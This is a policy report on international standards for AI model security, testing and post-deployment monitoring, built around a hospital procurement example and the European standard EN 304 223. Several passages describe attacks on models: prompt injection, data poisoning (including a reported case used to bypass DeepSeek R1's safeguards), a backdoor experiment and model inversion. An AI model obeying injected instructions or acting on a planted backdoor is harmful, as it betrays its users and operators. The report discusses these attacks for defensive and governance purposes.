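# International standards for AI model cybersecurity, evaluations and post-deployment monitoring: the gaps and the case for public funding

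## What is a technical standard, and what would one settle for AI models?

A technical standard is a document, approved by consensus by a recognised body, that sets out requirements, guidance or test methods for repeated use. Standards specify the size of A4 paper, the shape of mains plugs and the way laboratories measure cholesterol. They are voluntary unless a law or contract makes them binding. Much trade and regulation still relies on them, because they let people who don't know each other agree in advance on what counts as good enough.

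People who build, buy, audit or regulate AI models need the same kind of agreement. They need to decide whether a model is safe from theft and tampering (cybersecurity), whether its test results can be trusted (evaluation), and whether anyone will notice when it goes wrong in use (post-deployment monitoring). Standards bodies, government agencies and developers have produced documents in all three areas, but these differ considerably in type and authority, and only some are standards.

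### Standards, laws and looser documents

The World Trade Organization's *Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade*, a treaty on product rules, distinguishes standards, which are voluntary, from "technical regulations", which are mandatory. The treaty also covers documents that a body has adopted without consensus. The standards profession usually uses a stricter definition, which the Croatian Standards Institute (HZN) reproduces in *Concepts, terms, definitions* and which requires both consensus and approval by a recognised body. The stricter definition suits AI better because much of a standard's value to a buyer comes from knowing that the seller's rivals also accepted its terms.

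An international standard comes from a body open to members from all over the world. Under the WTO treaty, a body is regional if only some countries can join. People call a European standard "internationally recognised" when it wins acceptance far outside Europe, but it is still a regional standard.

Laws often rely on standards for detail. The EU's AI Act requires human oversight that is "effective" and data whose statistical properties are "appropriate", but these words are too vague for an engineer to build to. Standards are meant to turn such phrases into steps that a company can carry out, as the Carnegie Endowment (2024), a US think tank, explains. In the EU, a company that follows a harmonised standard, which European bodies write at the European Commission's request, can be presumed to comply with the law. According to the Commission's *General FAQ*, no code of practice offers that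 benefit. The presumption applies only once the Commission has cited the standard in the EU's Official Journal, according to Smith's *Understanding the different types of standards relevant to EU AI Act compliance*.

Best-practice guidance is advice that an agency, a network or an industry group issues without a consensus vote. Some standards also contain only guidance, so a buyer cannot tell from the word "standard" whether there is anything to check. *Global AI Governance Overview* (2025) contrasts two standards from ISO and the IEC, the main international standards bodies in this field. An outside auditor can certify an organisation against ISO/IEC 42001, which covers the management of AI, but not against ISO/IEC 42005, which offers a method for assessing how an AI system affects people and society.

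A benchmark is a set of tasks with a scoring rule. Any research group can publish one, and two developers who report scores on the same benchmark may have used different prompts, different tools and different numbers of attempts. Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025) note in *International Agreements on AI Safety*, a review of treaty proposals, that a change of prompt can shift a system's results significantly. A standard built around the benchmark would specify the prompts, the tools and the number of attempts.

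Developers also write safety policies that set out what they will test for and how they will respond. Some are detailed, but the developer judges its own compliance and can rewrite the policy when it becomes inconvenient. In *Standards, Incentives, and Evidence*, an essay on governing frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models of the day), Brundage uses "standard" more loosely, for any detailed and shared account of what counts as "safe and secure enough". He points out that such an account could exist without a formal technical standard, and that some formal standards sit behind a paywall and few people read them. A committee's approval therefore doesn't make a standard successful if nobody uses it.

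### Three kinds of standard

Three kinds of standard can apply to a bicycle helmet. A management-system standard covers how the factory runs, including who approves a new design, what happens to a bad batch, and how complaints reach the designers. A requirement standard covers the helmet itself, and might limit the jolt that reaches the rider's head in a fall. A test-method standard covers how a laboratory measures that jolt, including the height of the drop, the shape of the anvil and the instrument inside the dummy head.

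The cap is nearly useless without an agreed test method, because a manufacturer can choose the gentlest drop. If there is an agreed method but no cap, buyers get a number and have to decide for themselves whether it is good enough. That may be the best anyone can do in a young field.

*The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* (2024) borrows a different list of five types, which adds standards for terminology and for interfaces between systems. It then merges measurement with product testing and performance, on the ground that they largely overlap for frontier AI. Buyers still benefit from separating the limit from the measurement, because scientists can agree on how to measure a property of a model years before anyone agrees on how much of it is acceptable.

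Most confusion arises over management systems, because those are what the certificates cover. In guidelines for companies advertising their quality or environmental management certificates, ISO (2003) told them to keep certification marks off products and packaging, since the auditor had certified the system behind the product and not the product itself. Bureau Veritas, a certification company, likewise allows clients to put a product-certification mark on a product, but not a management-system mark.

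An audit against ISO/IEC 42001 establishes whether an organisation's management system meets the standard's requirements. It does not evaluate the AI system being managed. *CEDAR-42001* (2026), a proposal for adding technical detail to such audits, states that the standard does not certify a deployed system's safety or security. Certification does not establish compliance with the EU's AI Act either. The European Commission considers the standard's goals and definitions out of line with the quality management system that the Act requires, partly because the two address different risks. The Joint Research Centre, the Commission's science service, finds that international AI standards tend to protect the objectives of the organisation using AI, whereas the Act is about harm to individuals.

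A certificate's duration and scope further limit what a buyer can infer about a model. Certificates for AI management typically last three years, with a surveillance audit each year, according to *Bridging AI Risk Frameworks* (2026). A developer can release several models between audits, and the certificate stays the same whether they are good or bad. It also covers only the activities and sites named on it, so the logo on a developer's website may refer to a certificate for some other part of the business.

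Such certificates can still be useful, because some of what a buyer wants to know is about the organisation, such as whether staff who leave lose their access and whether a reported fault reaches someone with the authority to act. A good audit can establish such things, but it cannot show how often a particular model makes a particular mistake.

### From a standard to a certificate worth having

Conformity assessment means checking whether a product, process or organisation meets a standard. Electropedia, the IEC's online vocabulary, defines it as a "demonstration that specified requirements" are met, and includes testing, inspection and certification. ISO's *Conformity assessment* gives a blood test as an example of testing and the regular check on a fire extinguisher as an example of inspection. Certification is an independent body's written assurance that the requirements are met. The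 maker can also do the checking itself, which is cheaper but less persuasive.

How much checking is worth paying for depends on what happens if the product falls short. *Conformity Assessment*, published by the ITU, the UN's telecommunications agency, says the case for compulsory assessment is stronger where health or safety is at stake, and suggests simpler, cheaper checks where the worst outcome is poor performance.

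Accreditation is formal recognition that an assessor is competent to carry out a given kind of assessment. The ISO guidelines describe it as "like certification of the certification body". ISO itself does not certify anyone, so the common phrase "ISO certified" is misleading. Separate certification bodies issue certificates, national accreditation bodies accredit the certifiers, and Global Accreditation Cooperation connects the accreditation bodies internationally. Countries can also sign mutual recognition agreements, under which each accepts the other's tests and certificates.

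Without a standard, each assessor invents its own criteria, and buyers cannot compare favourable reports on two models. Without conformity assessment, the buyer has only the developer's word; as Brundage observes, a company can say that it follows a set of standards, but outsiders need evidence to believe it. Without accreditation, assessors still issue certificates, but a buyer has trouble telling a demanding assessor from a lenient one, and a developer has an incentive to hire the lenient one. Accreditation is voluntary, and ISO cautions that an unaccredited body is not necessarily a bad one, but the buyer has to find another way to judge it. Where countries do not recognise each other's results, a developer must pay for the same check again in each market.

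Accredited certification of AI management systems began only in 2024–2025, and *LAAF* (2026), a proposed accountability framework for applications built on language models, calls the evidence on adoption thin. Assessment of the models themselves is less developed still. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, wrote in 2024 that evaluations could not yet serve as certification that a system is safe (quoted in Scholefield and colleagues). Accreditors cannot vouch for an assessor's competence in carrying out evaluations that experts do not yet trust.

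### Where the three domains begin and end

In this report, cybersecurity means protecting a model and its surroundings from attack. The model's weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model, are the most important thing to protect because anyone who copies them can run the model. The surroundings include the training data, the computers the model runs on and the software that connects it to other systems.

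A model's skill at hacking is separate from its security. A model might be excellent at breaking into other people's networks while its own server is badly defended, or the reverse. Measuring that skill is part of evaluation, which covers structured tests of what a model can do, how it tends to behave and how well its safeguards hold. Scholefield and colleagues make the same distinction. They report a list of dangerous capabilities to test for that includes cyber-offence, deception and weapons acquisition, and treat the developer's security as a separate requirement with its own audit.

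Post-deployment monitoring means collecting evidence about a model's behaviour, use and effects after release, and acting on it, so keeping logs that nobody reads does not qualify.

Some problems span more than one of these areas. In prompt injection, for example, an attacker can hide instructions in a document so that a model reading it will obey them. Building defences against this is cybersecurity, measuring how often they fail is evaluation, and detecting attempts in live use is monitoring. A standards committee that addresses only one of these will give buyers incomplete guidance.

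### A hospital group goes shopping

Suppose a hospital group wants software to summarise patient records and draft discharge letters. The software supplier pays a frontier developer for access to the underlying model, which runs on a cloud company's machines. The hospital group's board asks whether someone could steal or alter the model, whether to trust the test results in the sales brochure, and who will notice if the model fails in use. The supplier replies with a genuine management-system certificate, but it doesn't answer any of these questions.

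A usable security standard would have to address both theft and alteration of the model. Theft matters to the hospital as well as the developer, because a thief who holds a copy can search it for weaknesses and then use them against the hospital's service. Alteration is worse, since a tampered model could misstate doses in letters that otherwise read well. The standard would have to list what needs protection: the weights, the supplier's own adjustments to the model, and the link to the patient records. It would also have to specify the kind of attacker that the defences should withstand, because measures that stop a criminal gang may not stop a foreign intelligence service. It would need requirements that someone can check, such as limits on who may copy the weights and a way to prove that the model now running is the one the developer released. It should assign responsibility for each protection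 among the four organisations involved, because each could otherwise assume that another is handling it. It should also specify what evidence the hospital gets to see, since a full account of the defences would be useful to an attacker.

Before trusting a test result, the board needs to know whether the test measures what the hospital cares about. Suppose the brochure reports 94% on a set of medical exam questions. The hospital wants a model that leaves nothing important out of a letter, which is a different skill from passing exams. The degree to which a test measures what its users take it to measure is called construct validity. The same problem appears in tests for dangerous abilities. Scholefield and colleagues relay an argument by a researcher named Righetti that a model failing such a test is probably safe as far as that risk goes, but one that passes is not necessarily dangerous,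 because answering biology questions is not the same as helping a novice make a weapon. A failed test is reassuring only if the testers tried hard to bring out what the model can do, using suitable prompts, tools and settings. Specialists call this work elicitation.

A usable evaluation standard would have to tie the test to a stated use. It would require the tester to report the exact version of the model, the prompts and tools, the number of runs and how much the results varied between them. The tester would also have to check whether the questions had appeared in the training data, since the score would then partly reflect memory. The standard would set out who may run and grade the test, and what interest they may have in the outcome. It is less clear whether it should also set a pass mark. The error rate a hospital can tolerate in discharge letters, for example, is partly a medical judgement,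 and a committee of AI engineers may not be the right body to make it.

Suppose the developer updates the model one night and the letters occasionally start to leave blood thinners off the list of medicines. A doctor who spots the omission corrects the letter and moves on, and a week later a doctor in another building does the same. Nobody may connect the errors for months, because the hospital can't see inside the model and the developer can't see what happens to patients. A usable standard would specify what the hospital and the supplier must record, what counts as an incident, how serious or frequent a fault must be before someone reports it, to whom and how fast. The developer would have to give notice of updates, and somebody would need the authority to switch the service off or go back to the earlier version. All of this has to work without sending patients' records to a software company,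 which rules out the simplest design, in which the developer reads everything.

The hospital group could try to write these terms into its own contract, but it would have to design a security, testing and monitoring regime from scratch. The developer has many other customers and little reason to accept one buyer's wording. The next hospital would write different terms. With a standard, both contracts could name the same document, and one assessor could check the developer's compliance once for all its customers.

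## Who writes AI standards, and how does a draft become an international one?

Two hospitals can name the same document in their contracts only if their suppliers accept the authority of whoever wrote it. Many organisations publish documents on AI safety and security, and they differ mainly in who votes on the text. The voters may be countries, companies or individual engineers, and some organisations hold no vote.

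### Bodies that can issue a standard

ISO and the IEC share a committee for information technology, JTC 1. Its subcommittee SC 42 covers AI in general, while another, SC 27, covers information security, cybersecurity and privacy, including attacks on AI systems.

SC 42 first met in April 2018, according to a committee history from ISO/IEC JTC 1 (2024). By December 2020, ISO counted six published standards and 31 participating countries. A later catalogue page, iTeh Standards' *ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42*, lists 45 published standards. Much of that work covers terminology, data quality and management, so the total is a poor measure of how well the committee addresses the hospital's three questions. Two projects are more relevant. In April 2023 SC 42 approved work on a technical report about benchmarking the quality of AI systems and agreed to hold a ballot on guidance for human oversight. An overview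 of benchmarking is not yet a test method that two laboratories could both follow.

SC 27 wrote ISO/IEC 27090, a full international standard that gives guidance on understanding, detecting and mitigating attacks on AI systems. ISO (2026) published it in October 2026.

The International Telecommunication Union (ITU) is the UN agency for telecommunications, and its standards arm, ITU-T, issues documents called Recommendations. Governments are its full members, and companies and universities can join the technical work. The Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE) is a professional association based in the United States. Individual engineers or companies vote on its standards, and countries have no vote.

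Two committees write European standards on AI. JTC 21, a joint committee of CEN and CENELEC, drafts the standards that the European Commission requested to support the AI Act, and is behind schedule. ETSI, which began as a telecommunications standards body, has a committee on securing AI. ETSI's members are mostly companies, some from outside Europe, along with government agencies and research bodies. ETSI can issue a Technical Specification with only its members' approval. For a European Standard, or EN, it also needs the votes of Europe's national standards bodies, which must then adopt the text and withdraw any national standard that conflicts with it.

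China's national committees write standards for use in China. One of them, TC 260, covers cybersecurity, and a separate AI subcommittee follows the work of SC 42. China also helps write international standards. As of November 2024, a Chinese expert led one of SC 42's five main working groups, and experts from Canada, the United States, Ireland and Japan led the others.

These bodies overlap in membership and subject and have arrangements to limit duplication. ISO lists ETSI, IEEE, the ITU and the European Commission among the organisations in liaison with SC 42, which gives them access to its documents. In 2022, SC 42 also set up a group to consider developing some of JTC 21's projects jointly, under an existing cooperation agreement between ISO and CEN.

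### Bodies that supply the material

Much of the technical knowledge about frontier models is outside the standards committees, in government institutes and the companies that build the models. Their documents can influence a standard long before any committee votes on it.

In the United States, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes frameworks and measurement research, and its Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tests advanced models. Despite their names, neither issues international standards. The American National Standards Institute (ANSI), a private non-profit body, casts American votes in ISO and runs SC 42's secretariat. NIST staff can take part in committees as experts, and other countries can copy a NIST framework, but wide use does not make it an international standard.

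The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science brings together government bodies that study and test advanced AI. Its ten members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. It began in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. It took its current name after a meeting in San Diego in December 2025, where the UK became coordinator, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. The Network works on shared methods for measuring what advanced AI can do. Its members can agree on good practice without the public drafts and formal ballots of a standards body, which should make it quicker. Most countries, including China and India, are not members, so the Network's guidance would need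 to pass through a wider body to become an international standard.

The Frontier Model Forum is an industry group whose members develop frontier models. The Coalition for Secure AI is a broader alliance of companies working on AI security. OpenAI helped to found the Forum and takes part in the Coalition, SC 42 and a NIST-led consortium, according to its paper *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI*. The paper describes this activity as a mixture of standards and "pre-standardization" work. The same company can therefore help to develop a practice in an industry group and later argue for it in a standards committee. Committees need the knowledge of people who run frontier models, so this overlap isn't necessarily improper. But a committee should not treat support from several industry groups as independent confirmation if the same few companies belong to all of them.

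The Appia Foundation is the newest of these groups. The Linux Foundation (2026), a non-profit that hosts open-source projects, launched it on 17 June 2026 with 13 members: OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Mastercard, Siemens, Schneider Electric, Mitsubishi Electric, Omron, Ericsson, Arm, Nemko, Naaia and Armilla AI. Appia plans to publish free specifications that turn existing standards into criteria an assessor can check. One layer of the specifications will contain requirements and guidance, and another will contain material for assessors, such as testing criteria and descriptions of the types of component under test.

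Appia's most useful idea is that companies should be able to reuse evidence from earlier in the supply chain. In the hospital example, the frontier developer would show that its model met the relevant modules, and the software supplier would reuse that evidence and have only its own part assessed. The hospital would avoid paying for the same check twice. This works only if the developer's evidence still applies after the supplier has changed the prompts, added tools or adjusted the model, which is often doubtful for AI.

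Appia's specifications will not be international standards when they appear, because no country votes on them. Appia has not announced plans to certify anyone, and OpenAI expects third parties to do the checking. Appia intends to build on ISO/IEC standards rather than replace them, so where those standards have no test for a model property, it will have to borrow or invent one. The founding members include three companies that build frontier models, a testing firm and an insurance business that wants to price AI risk, but no government, consumer group or university. It is too early to judge the criteria because the launch announced a plan, not a finished specification.

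### From proposal to publication

Standards bodies follow broadly similar steps. AI Standards Hub's *Standards at a glance* summarises them in six stages and notes that the details vary. The ISO and IEC procedure is the most relevant here. Its current rules are in the 2026 edition of the *Directives, Part 1*, which puts both organisations under a single set of procedures for the first time (ISO/IEC, 2026).

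Countries take part through one national standards body each. On any committee, a national body can be a participating member, which must vote and contribute to meetings, or an observing member, which can comment and attend. It can also stay out. Every national body may vote on the late drafts, whatever its status.

**Preliminary work** is an optional stage in which a committee can study a subject that isn't ready for a standard. The work lapses if no proposal follows within 24 months.

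**Proposal.** A national body, another committee or certain partner organisations can propose a new standard. Participating members normally have 12 weeks to vote. Two-thirds of those voting must approve, and at least four of the approving countries must promise to supply experts, or five if the committee has more than 16 participating members. A proposal with enough votes can therefore still fail because too few countries will supply experts.

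In the drafting stage, experts in a working group write successive drafts until they agree on one. This stage has no ballot and no fixed duration.

**Committee stage.** The committee's members usually have eight weeks, and at most 16, to comment on the draft. The committee must respond to every comment and may need several drafts. The chair then decides whether there is consensus, meaning general agreement without sustained opposition on important points from a significant part of the interests concerned. A determined opponent has a right to be heard but cannot veto the draft. A committee can skip this stage if its experts already agree.

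At the enquiry stage, all national bodies have 12 weeks to vote on the draft. It is approved if at least two-thirds of the votes from participating members are in favour and no more than a quarter of all votes are negative. Abstentions and negative votes without technical comments do not count.

Countries outside the committee can change the result, because their votes count towards the one-quarter limit on negative votes but not towards the two-thirds threshold. Suppose 32 participating members vote, 22 in favour and 10 against. The draft clears the two-thirds threshold with 69%, but it fails because 31% of the votes are negative. If another 12 countries from outside the committee vote in favour, the negative share drops to 23% and the draft passes. Outside votes can also defeat a draft that the committee supports by 25 to 7. If 12 outside countries vote and six of them oppose it, 13 of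 the 44 votes, or 30%, are negative.

**Approval.** A draft that passes the enquiry without technical changes can go straight to publication. Otherwise the national bodies receive a final draft and have six weeks to vote on it under the same thresholds. Nobody can change the technical content at this point.

**Publication.** ISO or the IEC corrects any remaining errors and publishes the standard within six weeks.

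The default voting and comment periods add up to 38 weeks, even if every draft succeeds at the first attempt. Drafting takes most of the remaining time. An older ISO planning chart sets out tracks of 18, 24 and 36 months, counted from approval of the proposal. The 36-month track allows about 23 months to prepare the enquiry draft and the 24-month track about 11, while both allow about 13 months for translation, voting, revision and publication. A committee can therefore save time mainly by drafting faster, which is hard when scientists don't yet know how to measure what the standard covers.

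Those tracks are targets, and the formal limit is looser. ISO and IEC automatically cancel a project that has not reached the approval stage after 36 months, although a committee can get one extension of up to 12 months. Time spent on trials between laboratories doesn't count towards the limit. That exception could be valuable for AI evaluation, where a committee ought to check whether different laboratories get the same result before it standardises a test.

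Even a modest project can be scheduled to take the full 36 months allowed. ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42 (2024) set that timetable for an amendment to its standard on AI terminology, with publication due in October 2026.

A complete standard can take about four years, as ISO/IEC 27090 did. Its working group started in 2022, according to ISO27001security, a practitioners' website. The British Standards Institution issued a draft in April 2025 (BSI, *Draft ISO/IEC 27090 Cybersecurity*, 2025). ISO/IEC (2026) recorded the final draft in March 2026, and publication followed in October. The last 18 months came after the British draft, so writing was not the only slow part.

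### Shorter routes

Committees can publish lesser documents when a full standard isn't yet possible. One of these, the Technical Specification, suits a subject that is still developing. It can contain requirements, and after drafting it needs only one eight-week ballot, with approval from two-thirds of the participating members who vote. ISO/IEC even allow competing Technical Specifications that offer different technical solutions, as long as they don't conflict with an existing international standard. This is probably better for a young science such as model evaluation than forcing an early choice between methods. The drawback for buyers is that a Technical Specification reflects less agreement than a full standard.

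A committee can also adopt a document that someone else has already published. One of its participating members, its secretariat or a partner organisation with the highest liaison status proposes the document, with the original publisher's consent. If the committee approves the proposal in a four-week ballot, the document goes straight to the 12-week enquiry vote. If it passes and needs no immediate technical changes, ISO or the IEC can publish it. The ballots and the publication period take 22 weeks in total, plus time for paperwork in between.

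An industry consortium can apply to submit documents by a similar route, subject to an eight-week ballot on whether the committee recognises it. Two of the Linux Foundation's earlier specifications, OpenChain and SPDX, became ISO/IEC standards through an older version of this route. Appia could try it too. MLCommons, a consortium that publishes AI benchmarks, could also try it because it already has the highest liaison status with SC 42.

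A drawback of adoption for AI is that the fast process ends if the vote shows that the text needs immediate technical changes. The document then either returns to its publisher or enters the ordinary procedure. The fast process works best for documents that were nearly finished and widely acceptable before they were submitted. After adoption, either an ISO or IEC committee or the original publisher maintains the document, and a publisher that wants to revise it must go through the adoption process again.

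### Who sits on the committees, and who pays

National standards bodies usually form their positions in "mirror" committees, which follow the work of international committees. India's mirror committee for SC 42 is LITD 30, and the Bureau of Indian Standards says such committees give the country's opinion on each draft. In Germany, a group under the national standards body follows SC 27's working group on security controls, according to the listing for DIN's *ISO/IEC FDIS 27090* (2026). A company that wants to change a draft can therefore work through its national mirror committee, and a large multinational may be able to do so in several countries.

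A national body or partner organisation appoints the experts in an international working group, but they act in a personal capacity and do not represent their country. ISO's guide to the process calls them independent experts, which here means independent of the national delegation. An engineer can serve as one while employed by a company whose products the standard will cover.

Experts usually receive no fee for the work. ISO/IEC describe the total cost as national bodies' spending, the Geneva offices (funded mainly by national members' dues), travel, and the value of experts' time. Employers normally cover the travel and time, which favours people whose employers have a commercial reason to send them. Remote meetings reduce travel costs but not the hours experts spend. ISO also charges customers 204 Swiss francs for a copy of ISO/IEC 27090.

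Chairs and working-group leaders must set aside their national position. A committee chair has no vote, but judges whether consensus exists and decides with the secretariat how to handle comments. The country that provides the secretariat must staff it. A participating member can lose its status if it fails to vote on a required ballot, or misses two successive meetings and has no expert on the work, and then doesn't respond to a reminder.

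Under these rules, a country with a small AI industry has the same vote as the United States or China. It may have far less influence, because working groups draft the text before anyone votes, and a country with no experts to spare for them can weigh in only after most of the choices have been made.

### What makes a standard "international"

Under the World Trade Organization's treaty on product rules, governments that write technical regulations should generally base them on relevant international standards, unless those would be ineffective or inappropriate. An international standard may therefore influence the law in many markets at once, so a developer has more to gain from one than from a national standard of equal quality.

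The treaty does not list the bodies that qualify, but the WTO's committee on the subject has set out six principles. A body should be transparent, publishing its plans and drafts, and open to all WTO members' national bodies without discrimination. It should work impartially and by consensus, without favouring particular suppliers or countries. Its standards should be effective and relevant, responding to actual needs, and coherent, without duplicating other international standards. It should also attend to developing countries' needs by helping them to participate.

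Governments disagree about which organisations' standards count as international. EU law names only ISO, the IEC and the ITU as international standardisation bodies. The United States has long preferred to judge whether a standard is international by how it was written, which leaves room for organisations such as IEEE. An IEEE standard on AI could therefore count as international in the United States but not in the EU.

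ISO and IEC also apply a test they call global relevance. Before starting a project, a committee should ask whether one solution could work in major markets around the world, or whether the standard would need to offer options for legitimate differences between them. If neither is possible, the work should not proceed as an international standard. This is a serious obstacle for any AI standard that depends on local law or values. It is less serious for a method of measuring how often a model's defences fail, because countries can all use the same method and each set their own limit on the failure rate.

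### How a set of guidelines became a European standard

The European standard on AI cybersecurity, ETSI EN 304 223, went through four documents in 25 months, and a different group approved each one.

In November 2023 the UK's National Cyber Security Centre and the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency published *Guidelines for Secure AI System Development*, with support from agencies in other countries. The guidelines had expert authority but were not binding. The agencies agreed on them without giving companies a vote, and companies had not promised to follow them.

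The UK government then developed a voluntary code of practice. It consulted publicly in 2024 and published the code on 31 January 2025, 14 months after the guidelines. The code set out principles for developers and operators, who could object to them during the consultation. It was still the policy of one country, which could revise it alone.

ETSI published Technical Specification TS 104 223 in April 2025, three months after the UK government published the code of practice it was based on. ETSI could move quickly because the UK had already done much of the drafting. ETSI is a recognised standards body whose members include companies and public agencies from many countries, so a buyer outside the UK could now cite the document without appearing to adopt British policy.

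The final step, the European Standard, took another eight months. *ETSI sets out new European standard to strengthen AI cyber security*, from the British technology trade association techUK, dates the release to December 2025; ETSI publicised it in January 2026. At this stage, the national standards bodies voted and took on a duty to adopt the result. EN 304 223 was produced more quickly than ISO/IEC 27090 and is also more demanding, because it sets minimum security requirements across the life of an AI system, while ISO/IEC 27090 offers guidance on threats.

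The UK, in turn, planned to update its code to match the standard developed from it, according to techUK. ETSI had also produced guidance to accompany the requirements and was developing TS 104 216, on how to assess whether an organisation meets them. Until TS 104 216 is finished, two assessors could interpret the same requirement differently.

techUK calls EN 304 223 a "global standard", but it is still a regional one. To become international it would have to pass through a body such as ISO/IEC. ETSI's liaison status with SC 42 would allow it to propose adoption, but the committee would first have to confirm that the text fitted its remit and did not conflict with ISO/IEC 27090.

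The case is encouraging, but it may be hard to repeat for other AI standards. Security specialists already had decades of experience with access controls, software updates and incident response, and much of that applies to AI. Governments also did a good deal of the early writing. A standard for evaluating dangerous capabilities would start with less scientific agreement, and its drafters would need to settle disputes that could mostly be left out of the security guidelines.

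### Current projects

The table below gives the latest confirmed stage of each project. It omits ITU-T, IEEE, JTC 21 and the Chinese committees, which also work on AI, because their current drafts have no confirmed stage. A dash means that no project is confirmed, though the body may still have work under way.

| Body | Cybersecurity | Evaluation | Post-deployment monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC SC 27 | ISO/IEC 27090, guidance on threats to AI systems: published October 2026 | — | — |
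| ISO/IEC SC 42 | — | Technical report on benchmarking AI system quality: project approved April 2023 | Guidance on human oversight, a related subject: proposal ballot agreed April 2023 |
| ETSI | EN 304 223, baseline requirements: published December 2025. TS 104 216, conformity assessment: in development December 2025 | — | Security during operation and monitoring, as part of EN 304 223: published December 2025 |
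| Appia Foundation | — | Testing criteria and evaluation guidelines: announced June 2026 | — |
| The Network | — | Shared measurement methods: continuing work, outside the formal standards process | — |

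## Which standards protect AI models from theft and tampering?

The hospital board first asked whether someone could steal or alter the model that drafts its discharge letters. Of the published standards, EN 304 223, the European standard on AI cybersecurity, comes closest to an answer. A developer that follows it will have an inventory of its assets, separate environments for training, and a plan for dealing with attacks. But the standard does not specify which attackers these measures must withstand, so the hospital still won't know whether they would stop a criminal gang, let alone a foreign intelligence service.

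### What an attacker might take or change

The weights are the most obvious target, since a thief could use them to run the model without the safeguards the developer built around it. Training data also needs protection because it may include private records or material that cost a lot to collect. So do the algorithms, meaning the developer's methods for training a model, which could save a rival many expensive experiments. The last asset is the running service, which includes the machines, the connections to other software and the system prompt, which gives the model standing instructions on how to behave.

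Security specialists usually divide their work into confidentiality (keeping secrets), integrity (preventing unauthorised changes) and availability (keeping the service running). In *AI Integrity*, Banerjee and Aarne (2026) apply this division to frontier models. They argue that developers already have a strong reason to maintain availability, because outages cost them revenue. Confidentiality gets some attention, and integrity gets the least.

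ETSI's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (EN 304 223, 2025) describes an attack called model inversion, in which someone infers sensitive training data from the model's answers. Any paying customer could attempt this without breaking into the system.

Data poisoning may be possible without a break-in, because an attacker can plant harmful material where a developer is likely to collect training data, such as on a public website. Banerjee and Aarne report that in 2025 a security researcher who calls himself Pliny the Liberator put malicious text in public code repositories that DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, used to train its R1 model. They say users could then bypass the model's safeguards. Their source is an account that Pliny co-wrote, so it is better evidence that this kind of attack is possible than of how reliably it works.

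In an experiment, Anthropic researchers needed only 250 malicious documents to plant a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a particular trigger sets off. This worked in models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters. Frontier models are much larger, so the result may not apply to them, but it gives less reason to expect that a bigger training dataset will dilute the effect of malicious documents.

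An intruder or a disloyal employee could also modify the model directly, by changing the weights or interfering with training. Prompt injection places instructions in text the model reads, such as a referral letter, and leaves the model itself unchanged.

### What ordinary security standards already cover

ISO/IEC 27001 is the main international standard for managing information security. An organisation that follows it assesses its risks, chooses controls to address them, and checks that the controls work. These cover, for example, who can log in, how the organisation vets its staff and suppliers, and what system activity it records.

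Much of this applies directly to AI. A thief might steal model weights through a stolen password, a bribed employee or an unpatched server, all of which security teams dealt with long before language models existed. ISO says the same in introducing ISO/IEC 27090, its new guidance on attacks against AI, but adds that conventional measures alone may not be enough.

For example, a developer may collect poisoned training data from a public website. Nobody has broken into the developer's network, so there may be no intrusion to detect. A general security standard requires the company to manage its risks, but a company that has never thought of data poisoning could easily leave it out of its risk assessment.

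Prompt injection is hard to prevent for a similar reason. The hospital's system is supposed to accept referral letters, so restricting who can send them does little good if a permitted sender's letter contains hidden instructions. The model has to treat the letter as information about a patient and ignore any commands in it.

Ordinary security techniques can detect some hidden changes to a model. A standard one is to calculate a cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the file. This can reveal tampering with the weights after the developer approved them, but not a backdoor that the model learned in training, because the backdoor was already in the approved file.

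### What EN 304 223 requires

The standard is 16 pages long, with about six pages of requirements, and is free to download. It covers AI models and systems, including those built on deep neural networks, such as generative AI. It is not designed for academics who build systems purely for research and don't intend to deploy them. National standards bodies had until 30 September 2026 to adopt it.

ETSI divides responsibility among developers, who create or adapt a model; system operators, who put it into service; and data custodians, who control the data and permission to use it. One organisation can have several roles. In the hospital example, the software supplier would be an operator, and also a developer if it adapts the model. The cloud company has no obvious role. The standard deals with cloud providers mainly by recommending that contracts with them support compliance.

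The requirements are grouped under 13 principles across five phases of a system's life, and each principle contains more specific provisions. A provision with "shall" is binding on anyone who claims to follow the standard, while one with "should" is advice. Infosecurity Magazine's *ETSI Unveils New Baseline Requirements for Securing AI* counted 72 provisions in the earlier technical specification. The European standard also has 72, of which 49 contain a "shall" and 23 contain only advice.

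| Phase | Principles | Example of a binding provision | Example of an advisory provision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secure design | 1. Raise awareness of threats. 2. Design for security as well as function and performance. 3. Evaluate threats and manage risks. 4. Enable human responsibility. | Give the AI system only the permissions on other systems that it needs | Build in ways for people to oversee the system |
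| Secure development | 5. Identify, track and protect assets. 6. Secure the infrastructure. 7. Secure the supply chain. 8. Document data, models and prompts. 9. Test and evaluate. | Use dedicated environments for development and tuning, with technical separation | Use independent security testers |
| Secure deployment | 10. Communicate with users and others affected. | Tell users where and how the system will use and store their data | Help users to contain the effects of a security incident |
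| Secure maintenance | 11. Provide updates and fixes. 12. Monitor the system's behaviour. | Log system and user actions | Analyse the logs for unexpected behaviour |
| Secure end of life | 13. Dispose of data and models properly. | Securely delete data and configuration details when retiring a system | — |

Some provisions deal with theft. Developers must limit access to their development environments, and those that let customers query a model over the internet must guard against attacks through that access, for example by limiting how fast a customer can send requests. The only provision that mentions model weights by name requires developers to put "proportionate protections in place" where weights or training data could be confidential.

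The provisions on poisoning are mostly about keeping records. Developers must document where public training data came from and how they obtained it, and the standard recommends noting the web address and the date. ETSI accepts that a developer will probably discover poisoned data only after training, "if at all". The records would help a developer check whether an attack affected its data, but only after somebody has discovered and reported the attack.

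To protect against later tampering, developers must publish hashes for the model components they share with others, so a hospital that downloads a model can check that it has the right one. The hospital in the example can't do this, because its supplier uses a model hosted in the cloud and the hospital never receives the file. It has to trust whoever runs the model.

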